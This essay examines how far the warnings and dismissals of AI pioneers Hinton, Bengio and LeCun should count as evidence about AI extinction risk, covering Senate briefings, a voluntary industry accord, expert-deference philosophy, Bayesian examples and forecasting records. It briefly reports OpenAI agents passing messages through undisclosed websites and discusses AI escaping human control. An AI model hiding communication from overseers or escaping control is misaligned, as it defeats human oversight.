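Hinton may have influenced Sanders earlier. They shared a stage at Georgetown University in November 2025 and discussed unemployment, chatbot companions and robot armies. The Georgetown Voice's *Do you think that is what Mr. Musk and Mr. Bezos had in mind?* (2025) quotes Sanders saying that the struggle was over "who controls it and who benefits from it", by which he meant billionaires or working people. Ten months later he warned that AI might escape human control. This is the most likely case in these records of a scientist changing a lawmaker's mind, but the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation happened during those ten months, and either could have had the same effect.

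Sanders said after the briefing that he sensed growing urgency among members of Congress. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, said that people should control AI and not the other way round. Cumhuriyet's *Nobel ödüllü bilim insanı Geoffrey Hinton yapay zeka konusunda uyarıda bulundu* reports both remarks. In *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*, Tegmark told Cirrone (2026) that concern about AI was finally breaking through in Washington. All three already wanted Congress to act, so their remarks are weak evidence that anyone else had changed position.

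A few days earlier, Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, had explained his resistance by telling CNN that under a moratorium the United States would "lose the race to China". He supported guardrails but thought companies should police safety themselves. Hinton's knowledge of neural networks does not help him answer the argument about China. A lawmaker who fears a Chinese superintelligence more than an American one could believe everything Hinton said about superintelligence and still agree with Johnson.

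Hawley held a hearing on "rogue AI" on 30 September. The New York Sun's preview, *Tech Experts To Testify on ‘Rogue AI’ Before Senate Subcommittee*, described him as leading "a small band of colleagues". By then the House had left Washington to campaign for the November elections. Neither Kennedy's bill nor Sanders's appears to have become law by December. Infokava's *Witkoff and Kushner tell senators US never stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine* mentions that Democrats won both chambers and will take control of them in January 2027. The elections may therefore affect both bills more than the briefing did, because committee chairmen who share Sanders's view could then hold hearings without Republican agreement.

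### An accord without scientists

Thirteen days after Hinton's briefing, Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, so a company can ignore it without breaking the law.

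No laureate signed the accord, and none had anything to promise in it. A president who wants auditors inside OpenAI can get them at once if its chief executive agrees, while Hinton can only advise the president to insist on them. Company heads can also refuse to cooperate, which gives them bargaining power that a scientist lacks.

The scientists' warnings may still have influenced the accord's terms. Bengio asked the Senate for independent audits in 2023, and companies have little reason to accept audits if they expect no trouble. But Amodei asked for audits at the same hearing, and by September 2026 the companies had to explain embarrassing accidents. The accord is also much closer to what Johnson wanted than to what Hinton wanted. Hinton has called for independent evaluators who work under government authority, whereas companies can withdraw from the accord.

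### Why open debate can fail

Scholars of international security have studied a similar problem, in which politicians and voters must judge a threat they cannot see for themselves. According to the marketplace-of-ideas theory, open debate protects democracies from exaggerated threats because officials have to defend their evidence in public, where journalists, opposition politicians and independent experts can expose its weaknesses. In *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* (2004), the political scientist Chaim Kaufmann asked why this protection failed before the 2003 American invasion of Iraq.

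He found several causes. The government of George W. Bush controlled the intelligence, so it could publish the parts that supported its case and keep the rest secret. Americans were also more willing to believe a president than his critics on national security. The press and the opposition party did little to challenge Bush, and the attacks of 11 September 2001 had left the public frightened. Independent experts objected, but they could not see the secret evidence and lacked the standing to outweigh a president who said he had seen it.

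A dispute over aluminium tubes illustrates the problem. Officials said Iraq was buying the tubes for centrifuges, which enrich uranium for nuclear weapons. Specialists at the Department of Energy, who knew far more about centrifuges, correctly thought the tubes were for ordinary rockets. But their full analysis was secret, and the officials' version reached most of the public first and got the most publicity.

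In September 2002, 33 international relations scholars, including Kenneth Waltz and Thomas Schelling, paid for a New York Times advertisement arguing against war with Iraq. They were among the most respected people in their field, but their eminence did not help them much. Congress authorised the use of force about two weeks later.

Kaufmann's account needs some changes before it fits AI. Companies hold most of the secret evidence, and governments depend on them for it. LeCun accuses companies of exaggerating the danger to win regulation that helps them, but a company that wants to avoid a lawsuit or a ban has a reason to keep its accidents secret. Without access to the evidence, outsiders would have trouble correcting either distortion. Kaufmann wrote about a threat that officials had exaggerated, but the same secrecy could also hide a real one.

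### Who can check the laboratories

Counter-expertise means independent experts who can check and contradict the experts who raise or dismiss an alarm. They need enough standing for people to listen to them, enough independence to say unwelcome things, and access to the evidence.

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun have the standing that Bush's critics lacked. Because they disagree, no politician can truthfully claim that all the leading scientists are on one side. Their independence is less clear, since Bengio and LeCun lead organisations with a stake in the dispute, though none of the three now works for a company that signed the accord.

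Eminent scientists have much less access to the evidence than investigators do. When Hinton and LeCun argue about the Hugging Face attack, they are interpreting other people's investigations. Hinton has not worked at a laboratory since 2023, and his Nobel Prize does not give him access to OpenAI's logs. Similarly, Waltz and Schelling had a strong general argument about Iraq but could not have told Congress what its aluminum tubes were for.

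Cotra came closer to being a counter-expert at Sanders's briefing because she had investigated what the agents did. Other outsiders have also made discoveries. Stan reports that in September 2026 six research groups said OpenAI's agents had used at least ten undisclosed websites to pass messages, besides the ones already known. An investigator doesn't need to be famous to establish such a fact, and both LeCun and Hinton would have to accept it.

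But investigators do not get much attention by themselves. After the briefing, NBC News and other outlets reported mainly on Hinton and his one-year deadline. Sanders was sensible to invite both Hinton, who could attract reporters, and Cotra, who could say what had happened in July. However, he held the session in private, so nobody outside the room can check whether Hinton's warning went further than Cotra's evidence. Bengio's 2023 testimony is easier to examine because the Senate published it.

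Public disagreement among laureates also does little to correct lawmakers' mistakes unless they hear the opposing case while they are still deciding. Blumenthal's witnesses in 2023 and Sanders's speakers in 2026 broadly agreed with one another about the danger. Each politician chose his own panel, and a chairman who shared LeCun's view could choose an equally distinguished panel that agreed with him.

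The accord's external auditors might provide some of the missing access, but a company that admits auditors voluntarily can also decide what to show them. Congress has a stronger tool because its committees can subpoena company records and question witnesses under oath. A committee could obtain the logs of the July attack, give them to investigators, and then question Hinton and LeCun together in public about the findings.

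## How much a famous scientist's opinion should count as evidence

Even if a Senate committee questioned Hinton and LeCun together, most viewers would be unable to judge the technical points themselves. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) called this the novice/2-expert problem in *Experts*. He asked whether someone who lacks specialised knowledge, and will not acquire it in time, can have good reasons to believe one expert over another.

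He compared the novice to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other. The juror did not see the crime, but she can find out whether each witness was there and has good eyesight. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that might do the same job for experts:

1. The arguments each expert gives, and how well each answers the other.
2. The number of other experts who agree with each.
3. What qualified people think of each expert, including degrees and prizes.
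4. Each expert's interests and biases.
5. Each expert's track record, meaning past predictions compared with what happened.

### What a novice can check

A novice who can follow an expert's argument may be able to judge it without relying on anyone's authority. But much of the argument usually consists of claims that only specialists can check. Goldman thinks a novice can still learn something from how experts respond to each other's objections. For example, if Hinton had an answer to each of LeCun's objections and LeCun never had an answer to Hinton's, a novice could infer that Hinton probably knew more, even without understanding any of the answers.

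In 2023 the New Statesman asked Hinton for the strongest argument against his position. According to Marginal Revolution's *What does Geoffrey Hinton believe about AGI existential risk?* (2023), he answered that LeCun thinks his position is rubbish, and that everything depends on whether ChatGPT understands what it is saying. LeCun held that a system has to act on the physical world to understand it. Hinton replied that this was "awfully tough on astrophysicists", who cannot act on black holes.

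LeCun could answer Hinton's reply by saying that astrophysicists spent their childhoods handling solid objects. The reply also doesn't address LeCun's separate argument that guardrails will keep advanced AI safe. A novice might still think Hinton won because his reply is quick and funny. Goldman warns that speed and polish are poor signs of knowledge, since good debaters and well-coached witnesses have both.

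Bengio does best on this test because he published objections to his own claims and tried to answer them. LeCun does worst on the most important point because his remark that machines did not evolve doesn't answer the argument about subgoals. Both judgments are uncertain where they rely on interviews, since reporters choose which answers to print.

Prizes are even less useful for deciding which scientist to believe. Goldman treats a credential as a kind of agreement among experts, who certify that someone has mastered the methods and facts they consider basic. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun all have the Turing Award, so it gives no reason to believe one over the others, and Hinton won his Nobel Prize for work on a different question. No institution certifies people to forecast whether AI will escape human control, and there is no settled body of facts on which to test them.

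Having a reputation as an expert is also different from being one. Giubilini, Gur-Arie and Jamrozik argue that nobody has expert authority unless the public regards them as an expert. Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, replies that the public is not equipped to settle disagreements between experts. The dispute over AI risk supports Watson, because the public has accepted both Hinton and LeCun as "godfathers" of AI, and they cannot both be right.

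An outsider can more easily discover what an expert stands to gain. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. The gap may exist because the companies funded studies of their most promising drugs, but a reader would still be wise to trust their favourable results less. Of the three laureates, Hinton has the least to gain now that he has left Google, while Bengio and LeCun each founded and lead an organisation that benefits from his view. This is a reason to give Bengio's and LeCun's opinions somewhat less weight, but not to believe the opposite.

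A bias shared by a whole field is harder to see than one person's. Many people who study AI safety chose the subject because they were already worried about AI, and many who build AI systems chose that work because they expected it to do good. A majority opinion in a poll of either group would partly reflect the views its members held before they joined.

Goldman thinks a track record may be the best evidence of all, because a novice can check a prediction after the event. Few people can calculate that there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day can see whether it happens. Someone who keeps getting such questions right must have knowledge that others lack, especially if each question had thousands of possible answers and a guess would almost certainly have failed.

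The three laureates passed a test like this when neural networks, which most of their field had dismissed, turned out to work. Their views on extinction cannot be tested in time. Humanity's survival to 2060 would not refute Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of extinction, and nobody would be left to assess that estimate if AI did wipe out humanity. A novice has to judge the laureates by their predictions about other things, such as when AI would replace radiologists, and decide how much those predictions say about their reliability on extinction.

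It is difficult to judge how much weight a well-known person's opinion deserves. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* considered how far people should rely on Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about superintelligence for two decades. After a long discussion with readers, its author said a second version would either drop the overall claim about how much to defer to Yudkowsky or defend it more explicitly.

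### Six questions for an appeal to an expert

Douglas Walton's *On a Razor's Edge* (2014) sets out conditions for an argument from authority. The expert must be speaking about their own subject, and even then the conclusion holds only provisionally. If a listener asks any of six questions, the conclusion is suspended until that question is adequately answered.

| Question | Hinton's warning | LeCun's dismissal |
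|---|---|---|
| How credible is the person as an expert? | Very, on neural networks | Very, on neural networks |
| Does the claim fall within the person's field? | Partly | Partly |
| What exactly did the person assert? | A 10% to 20% chance of extinction, though in one interview he only accepted a presenter's 10% | That he is not worried "at all" |
| Is the person reliable? | He has no employer to protect | His company gains if people lose faith in language models |
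| Do other experts agree? | Bengio and Russell do, LeCun and Ng do not | Ng does, Hinton and Bengio do not |
| What evidence supports the claim? | Reasons to expect danger, but none for the percentage | Reasons to doubt language models, but little for the guardrails |

An earlier version of the list, from 1989, also included the question of whether people were citing someone for expertise or merely for popularity or "celebrity status". Walton thinks listeners need such questions because a halo effect leads people to give an expert's opinion too much credit and to feel presumptuous if they challenge it. In *Appeal to Expert Opinion*, he stresses that experts can overwhelm a person's ability to decide even when they disagree with each other.

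Anyone who calls an expert unreliable needs evidence for that, and anyone who relies on an expert's opinion must be able to show that evidence supports it. By this rule, LeCun must do more than accuse people in AI safety of having an agenda, and a campaigner who quotes Hinton's 10% must explain where the number comes from, which Hinton himself has not done.

Suspending an argument does not refute its conclusion. Walton borrows an example from the philosopher John Pollock, in which someone believes an object is red because it looks red, then learns that a red light is shining on it. That person has lost the reason for the belief, but the object may still be red. Similarly, someone who discovers that Hinton's percentage is an intuition should go back to whatever she believed before she heard it, rather than conclude that AI is safe.

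The weakness of this method is that a novice may be unable to judge what is "adequate". She can ask LeCun why he expects guardrails to hold, but if she can't assess his reply, she is left with the problem she started with. The method also only sorts conclusions into those that stand and those that do not, while a lawmaker deciding how much to spend on a danger needs to know how much an opinion should raise or lower the estimate of its probability.

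### One warning in numbers

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction or permanently take control. She then learns that an eminent scientist, whom she had picked in advance, has warned of this danger. To use the warning as evidence, she has to estimate how likely such a scientist would be to give it if the danger were real and if it were not. She might estimate 60% and 30%, because some scientists would miss a real danger and others would be alarmed by a false one. The likelihood ratio would then be 60 ÷ 30 = 2.

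In 1,000 situations like hers, the danger would be real in 50, and the scientist would warn in 30 of those. He would also warn in 285 of the other 950. Only 30 of his 315 warnings would be correct, so a warning should raise her estimate from 5% to about 9.5%. Odds give the same result faster. A 5% chance is odds of 1 to 19. He is twice as likely to warn when the danger is real, so a warning doubles the odds to 2 to 19, which is 2 out of 21, or about 9.5%.

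All these numbers are invented, and the answer depends heavily on them. A warning that doubles the odds would raise an initial estimate of 0.1% to only 0.2%, but one of 30% to 46%. The initial estimate may also already reflect the warning. A reader who arrived at 5% after years of seeing Hinton in the news would count him twice if she now doubled her odds because of him.

The ratio is also debatable. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, contends that experts judging uncertain matters have much the same biases as novices and are not significantly more likely to be right. If so, the ratio might be only 1.1, which would raise 5% to 5.5%. An admirer of Hinton might propose a ratio of 10, which would raise it to 34%. That would mean eminent scientists hardly ever raise this alarm by mistake, or almost always raise it when they should. Such confidence in any of them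 is hard to justify, because whichever side is right, at least one of three men who know neural networks extremely well has misjudged the danger.

### Two warnings against one dismissal

LeCun's opinion is also evidence. If a scientist like him would dismiss the danger 20% of the time when it was real and 40% of the time when it was not, his dismissal has a likelihood ratio of 1/2 and cancels one warning with a ratio of 2. The result then depends on whether Bengio's warning adds evidence beyond Hinton's.

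Goldman explains why it might not by imagining a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers are no better evidence than the guru alone, because they would agree with him whether he was right or wrong. For two people who give the same warning, the combined likelihood ratio is:

(chance that Hinton warns if the danger is real ÷ chance that he warns if it is not) × (chance that Bengio then warns too if the danger is real ÷ chance that he then warns too if it is not)

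If Bengio copied Hinton, he would agree with him 100% of the time whether or not the danger was real, and the second part of the formula would equal 1. It would also equal 1 if he agreed 40% of the time in both cases. His agreement adds weight only if he is more likely to agree when Hinton is right. For example, if Bengio would join Hinton's warning 70% of the time when the danger was real and 50% of the time when it was not, the second part would equal 1.4.

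| How the reader treats Bengio's warning | Combined ratio | Her estimate, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 2 × 2 × 1/2 = 2 | 9.5% |
| Partly independent | 2 × 1.4 × 1/2 = 1.4 | 6.9% |
| A repetition of Hinton's | 2 × 1 × 1/2 = 1 | 5% |

The middle row looks closest to the truth. Hinton and Bengio share part of their reasoning, and they became alarmed in the same few months. But Goldman allows that someone can hear another person's reasons and still judge independently, by looking for objections and answering them. Bengio does roughly that in his 2023 post on rogue AI. LeCun trained under Hinton and disagrees with him, so people from this circle don't always agree.

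In *When experts disagree*, David Coady argues that followers can add weight to an expert's opinion and that Goldman's proof to the contrary relies on an illegitimate assumption. A follower's choice of leader could itself be informative. If a careful scientist could have followed either Hinton or LeCun and picked Hinton after studying both, his choice is some evidence that Hinton is more reliable, even if he has copied Hinton's opinions ever since.

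*The Value of Independence between Experts* (Wright 2024) distinguishes two kinds of independence, making up one's own mind and having a different perspective, and argues that both help prevent experts from agreeing on a mistake. Bengio may have made up his own mind, but he sees AI from much the same position as Hinton. Gary Marcus has a different perspective, and has argued with Hinton for years about how such systems work. Soon after Hinton left Google, Marcus wrote in *AI risks, short-term and long* that they still differed on the technical details but had converged on a picture of serious risk. Their agreement is stronger evidence than another signature from one of Hinton's former students would be. However, they agreed only about serious risk in general, and Marcus has since dismissed talk of human extinction by 2030.

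Hinton has complained that LeCun gives equally qualified experts too little weight. Giving them more weight might make LeCun's own estimate more accurate. But Dellsén argues in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy* that people who serve as experts for others should judge the evidence for themselves. If LeCun moved halfway towards Hinton out of respect, the public would hear two experts who nearly agreed and might not realise that one was partly repeating the other. The Reuters Institute (2026) similarly holds that democracy requires "adversarial exchanges, not quiet consensus".

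### The scientists nobody quotes

The reader in the example chose a scientist before she knew his opinion. News readers usually hear about a scientist because he has said something alarming, which greatly changes how much his opinion should count as evidence.

Suppose there are ten equally eminent scientists, and each has an independent 60% chance of warning about a danger if it is real and a 30% chance if it is not. A reporter looks for one who is worried and quotes him, so the reader learns only that at least one of the ten has warned. If the danger is real, the chance that all ten stay silent is 0.4<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.01%, so the chance of at least one warning is about 99.99%. If it is not real, the chance that all ten stay silent is 0.7<sup>10</sup>, or about 2.8%, so the chance of at least one warning is still about 97.2%. At least one warning is therefore only about 1.03 times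 as likely if the danger is real as if it is not.

| What the reader learns | Likelihood ratio | Her estimate, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|
| A scientist she picked in advance warns | 2 | 9.5% |
| At least one of ten warns | 1.03 | 5.1% |
| Exactly three of ten warn | 0.16 | 0.8% |
| Exactly five of ten warn | 1.95 | 9.3% |
| Exactly seven of ten warn | 23.9 | 56% |

Three warnings out of ten should make her less worried than she was at the start, because she would have expected about six if the danger were real. An article that quoted only those three would probably make her more worried. The figures in the last three rows are much too extreme for real scientists, who influence one another, but they show why a list of worried experts is weak evidence unless the reader knows how many were asked.

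Reassurance from an expert is also weaker evidence when a reporter has selected the expert, because a reporter who wants a calm one can nearly always find one, whether or not the danger is real. With the probabilities assumed for LeCun, the fact that at least one of ten eminent scientists dismisses the danger has a likelihood ratio of about 0.9, which lowers a 5% probability of danger to 4.5%.

The three laureates are a better sample than most lists of names because ACM grouped them in 2019 for their research, before Hinton or Bengio had raised the alarm. Asking all three therefore does not select for a particular answer. But three people is a small sample, and a reader who hears only Hinton, introduced as a Nobel laureate who fears extinction, faces the same selection bias as with the reporter who went looking for a warning. Surveys of the wider field avoid this bias if enough of the people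 asked reply.

### "Not silly" and "correct"

After Hinton won a Nobel Prize in 2024, a user of LessWrong, an online forum where many people who worry about AI write, started a thread titled *Why do you care that Geoffrey Hinton worries about AI x-risk?* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). The user had changed their own view very little because of either Hinton or LeCun, and guessed that people cited Hinton only because it helped win over the public and the elites.

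One writer, in a reply, took Hinton's concern as evidence that worrying about AI "isn't silly", rather than as evidence that the worry is correct. The writer argued that it is hard to dismiss the danger as a fantasy of nerds or a sales pitch by technology investors, as people often do, when the worried person has deep technical knowledge, is very clever, seems sane and has no obvious stake in frightening anyone.

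Hinton's warning about AI is much stronger evidence against the claim that "no serious scientist worries about this" than for the claim that "AI will destroy humanity." The first claim is about every serious scientist, so a single counterexample refutes it, even if someone went looking for one. The second is a prediction, and Hinton's warning is at best modest evidence for it, and can be almost none if he was chosen because he is worried.

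LeCun's opinion likewise shows that some well-informed people doubt the danger. Both views therefore deserve consideration, but the two men's fame adds little further support to either.

The chemist Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel Prizes, claimed that large doses of vitamin C helped people with cancer. Doctors at the Mayo Clinic took him seriously enough to run controlled trials, and they found no benefit. His reputation was a fair reason to test the idea, but not to prescribe the vitamin. For AI, the equivalent of those trials would be safety research, independent investigations of accidents and hearings with witnesses from both sides. A laureate's support is not enough to justify a ban on superintelligence, though a lawmaker could find a strong enough case in the arguments or in the size of the possible harm.

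Legitimacy and truth are partly connected. Someone might give the danger a one in 10,000 chance mainly because he thinks only cranks believe in it. When he learns that Hinton does, he should more than double his estimate, because his reason for such a low one is gone. He needs a new starting point, which might be 1% or 5%. The friend in the online essay who resisted every argument until Hinton spoke out may have been in this position. If so, a large change of mind was reasonable, though it came from correcting a mistake about who was worried.

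Another person in the thread called Hinton "the ultimate appeal-to-authority" and admitted that citing him was not very rational, but thought it even less rational to dismiss an idea because of its low status. Citing Hinton is a fair reply to someone who dismisses an idea for that reason, but his prizes don't rebut a technical objection, such as the claim that engineers can build an AI that accepts being switched off.

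### When a reader cannot follow the arguments

*The problem of graceful deference* lists questions such as whom to vote for, whether to get a vaccine and whether a pair of socks will wear out in three months. A person can become an expert on a few of them but has to rely on others for the rest.

Yudkowsky's essay *Argument Screens Off Authority* explains when deference stops being useful. In his example, a man hears a surprising claim about rocks from a famous geologist and thinks it 90% probable, then hears an equally surprising one from a delinquent 14-year-old and thinks it 10% probable. This difference is sensible while he has only their word. Once the speakers explain their reasons, he can judge those, and if he understood the arguments completely, he would learn almost nothing more from knowing who made them.

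Most readers can understand some of the arguments about AI but not all of them, so they can defer to a scientist on particular steps instead of on the conclusion. They have good reason to take Hinton's word that copies of a network can pool what they learn, because that is within his field. They have much less reason to take his word that a superintelligence would seek control, because that depends on what goals people give such systems and how closely people supervise them. Readers can follow the arguments about those questions almost as well as he can.

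Some people cannot assess the arguments about AI risk themselves, or do not have the time. In *Sea Monsters*, a dialogue in which intelligent sea creatures stand in for AI, Bob believes the creatures will end humanity but admits that he does not really understand why. He trusts the people who have studied the question most closely. His friend Alice answers that people who choose to study a danger were probably worried to begin with.

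A reader who commented on the dialogue sided with Alice. He judged the AI debate by its arguments, but said that if he could not understand them at all, he would defer to an average of the top names in machine learning, including Hinton, LeCun, Bengio and Sutskever, because an outsider can more easily see which scientist has built something that works than which philosopher is right. Another commenter would have given more weight to AI safety researchers, just as he would ask a food scientist who specialises in dairy about milk. Deferring to the top names in machine learning risks choosing people for the wrong skill, though favouring safety researchers risks choosing them for their opinions.

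Even a novice who has picked the right experts must decide how to average their estimates. Suppose one expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and another at 0.01%. The ordinary average is about 10%. Forecasters sometimes average the odds instead, by multiplying them together and taking the square root, which gives about 0.5%. The ordinary average is right if the novice thinks each expert is equally likely to be the one who understands the problem. Averaging the odds gives far more influence to an expert who is nearly certain, so it makes sense only if she thinks his certainty is justified. With a sceptic as confident as LeCun, she has to judge that for herself.

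## Whether building neural networks qualifies someone to forecast their dangers

Readers who defer to the most famous machine learning researchers assume that people who made neural networks work can also foresee how those networks will affect the world. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun have made enough predictions to test that assumption roughly, and surveys of AI researchers show how far the three differ from colleagues without famous prizes.

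### Experts outside their fields

In *Epistemic Trespassing*, the philosopher Ballantyne (2019) describes trespassers as people who are competent in one field and pass judgment on another without the competence it requires. He defines experts as people who have enough of a field's evidence to answer its questions responsibly and enough skill to interpret that evidence. Despite his prizes, Linus Pauling was not an expert on cancer medicine in this sense. After trials failed to show that vitamin C helped cancer patients, he accused the medical establishment of fraud, while makers of vitamin C tablets paid for his campaign.

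Some questions need evidence or skills from several fields. Ballantyne calls these "hybridized" and gives the example of the mass extinction that killed the dinosaurs, which palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers all study. In 1980 an outsider to these fields, the Nobel Prize-winning physicist Luis Alvarez, helped to answer that question by proposing that an asteroid had struck the Earth. He worked with his son Walter, a geologist, and two nuclear chemists who measured the iridium in a layer of clay, so the team had the skills he lacked.

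Human extinction from AI is a hybridized question too. Machine learning can help show whether larger networks will outthink people. But predicting whether companies would release a dangerous system to beat a competitor requires knowledge of business and politics, and predicting whether hospitals could contain an engineered virus requires knowledge of epidemiology. The laureates are outsiders on most of this. LeCun assumes that companies will install good guardrails and Hinton doubts it, but both are trespassing.

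Ballantyne thinks people may investigate questions outside their field but should usually avoid confident opinions about them. Hinton's statement that nobody knows how to estimate the odds meets this standard better than LeCun's "zero concerns". In *Mind the guardrails*, Levy and Varley think people who venture outside their field have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers recognise, but say they must also know when and to whom to defer. LeCun deferred on jobs, telling people to consult five economists instead of him, but he has not deferred to people who study AI safety.

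In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans separate contributory expertise, the ability to do a field's work, from what they later called interactional expertise, the ability to discuss it competently. Collins himself is the usual example of interactional expertise. After years of studying physicists who search for gravitational waves, he can discuss their work but not do it, according to a book review in American Scientist. In a 2006 test, most of the physicists who compared his written answers with those of a gravitational-wave physicist could not tell which were his.

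All three laureates have contributory expertise in neural networks. On keeping AI under human control, Hinton has something closer to interactional expertise, because he discusses the subject fluently but has done little technical work on it. Bengio has gained more direct experience by developing Scientist AI. Nobody has contributory expertise in superintelligence, because nobody has built a superintelligent system.

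### What carries over from the laboratory

*The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers* argues for giving the laureates extra weight. Each had worked on neural networks for 30 to 40 years, persisting through a dry period from the late 1990s to the mid-2000s. Most rival approaches to AI never achieved comparable results. The essay therefore gives the three more credit than it gives Judea Pearl, who worries about AI, or Melanie Mitchell, who does not, because both made their names with other methods.

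The success of neural networks is weaker evidence of foresight by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun than it looks. Many scientists spend decades on unpopular ideas that fail, so looking only at Turing Award winners makes stubbornness look like good judgment. The three also helped make their prediction come true by spending decades improving the method, whereas Hinton cannot make his forecast about human extinction more accurate through laboratory work.

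The essay adds that the pioneers may have been right for the wrong reason. They chose neural networks because the brain is made of neurons, but the networks probably work for other reasons, and backpropagation is not much like how brains learn. A reader objected that imitating the brain was sensible, since brains are so capable. The essay's writer replied that Hinton began to worry about superintelligence while developing a more brain-like learning method, when he realised that backpropagation would outperform it. This part of his alarm came from his own expertise, and it supports his claim that machines may learn better than people, but not his claim that they would seize control.

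The essay, written in 2023, also argues that the pioneers had fallen behind the people building the most advanced models. It counted only one major paper by any of them in the previous five years, on a method for learning from unlabelled images. This is a reason to ask current and recent laboratory staff instead, but their answers are at least as alarming:

- **Evan Hubinger of Anthropic** put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).
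- **Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind**, put it at about 50%, with no stated time limit, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026).
- **Marcus Williams of OpenAI** reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. The same paper gives this figure.

Irving was one of 12 current and former AI laboratory employees in a video series by the non-profit Palisade Research. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade approached people through its own contacts and acknowledges that members of safety teams are over-represented. The 12 are therefore not a fair sample of laboratory staff, but their answers show that some people much closer to the newest systems than Hinton share his fear.

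Being close to a technology may not help much in forecasting its effects on society. *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, analyzed over 80,000 predictions about politics and economics from 284 experts. The experts did only slightly better than chance and usually worse than simple rules such as assuming that present trends would continue. Those the media consulted most were less accurate than the rest. The study did not include the laureates, but its results are a reason to doubt that fame signals skill at forecasting.

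### What they predicted and what happened

*Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* argues that judges and jurors can often tell from credentials and track record when an expert is speaking outside their field. The laureates' best-known predictions have a mixed record.

| Forecaster and date | Prediction | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2015 | Human-level AI "no sooner than 2070" | Not yet testable, but Hinton abandoned it in 2023 |
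| Hinton, 2016 | Deep learning will do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten | Right for some narrow tasks, wrong for the whole job |
| LeCun, 2016 | Most machine learning will need no human labels | Largely right |
| Bengio, 2019 | Human-level AI "might take a very long time" | Too vague to score |
| LeCun, January 2022 | No language model will learn from text that an object moves with the table it rests on | Wrong by March 2023 |
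| Bengio, May 2023 | Developers could easily turn language models into systems that pursue goals | Right |

Hinton told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now" because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years, though he added that it might take ten. Both periods have now passed. In 2025 American training programmes offered a record number of radiology places, and the New York Times reported that the Mayo Clinic had 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

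Hinton's defence has some merit. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, radiologists who used AI to screen for breast cancer found 29% more cancers with 44% less reading. But radiologists also examine patients, advise other doctors and take responsibility for mistakes, and hospitals that can read scans faster may order more of them. Hinton, an expert in image recognition, knew much less about hospitals. If medical schools had followed his advice, patients would now be waiting longer for scans.

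That mistake fits the theory that experts go wrong when they leave their field, but LeCun's clearest mistake was about machine learning itself. On Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022, he described somebody pushing a table with an object on it. He believed no text explained that the object would move with the table, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. GPT-4, which OpenAI released 14 months later, answered such questions easily. LeCun can still argue that language models understand the physical world too poorly to control a robot, but he chose this example to show what they could never learn.

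LeCun also made one of the better predictions of the period. At a conference in December 2016 he said, "If intelligence is a cake, the bulk of the cake is unsupervised learning," meaning learning without human labels. Language models later learned this way, but they learned more from it than he expected.

Hinton called his forecast about radiologists "completely obvious" and LeCun said "never" in one of his, and both were wrong. Readers therefore have good reason to discount strong wording from either man, including LeCun's "zero concerns". Hinton now usually expresses more doubt than he did then. Bengio's record is too short to conclude much from, because his older remarks were vague and developers were already trying to build the goal-seeking systems he predicted.

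### How the wider field compares

The research organisation AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) covers the third survey, which had 2,778 respondents. AI Impacts did not publish the results of the fourth until September 2026, and the Hungarian news site Portfolio reported them in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

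Each survey asked when there would be a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The typical answer was 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. Before 2023, Hinton expected AI smarter than people in 30 to 50 years or longer, while the typical researcher in 2022 expected the survey's milestone in 37 years. Hinton, though a famous pioneer, was no better than his colleagues at foreseeing the advances that soon surprised them all. He shortened his estimate in 2023, the year they made their largest revision.

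In the 2024 survey, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, was 10%, and the mean was 18%. The median had been 5% in 2023, but opinion changed less than this doubling suggests. People tend to answer with round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so a modest shift in opinion can move the median from one to the other. The share of respondents who gave a figure of at least 10% rose from roughly 40% in 2023 to 51% in 2024.

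Hinton's 10% to 20% estimate is therefore close to the middle of the field, partly because he lowers it to allow for the opinions of people who are less worried, as he explained in 2024. *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, a page accompanying Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that Hinton's independent assessment is above 50%. Someone who cites both his published range and the survey as evidence is thus partly counting the same opinions twice. LeCun, who calls the risk tiny, is much further from the median.

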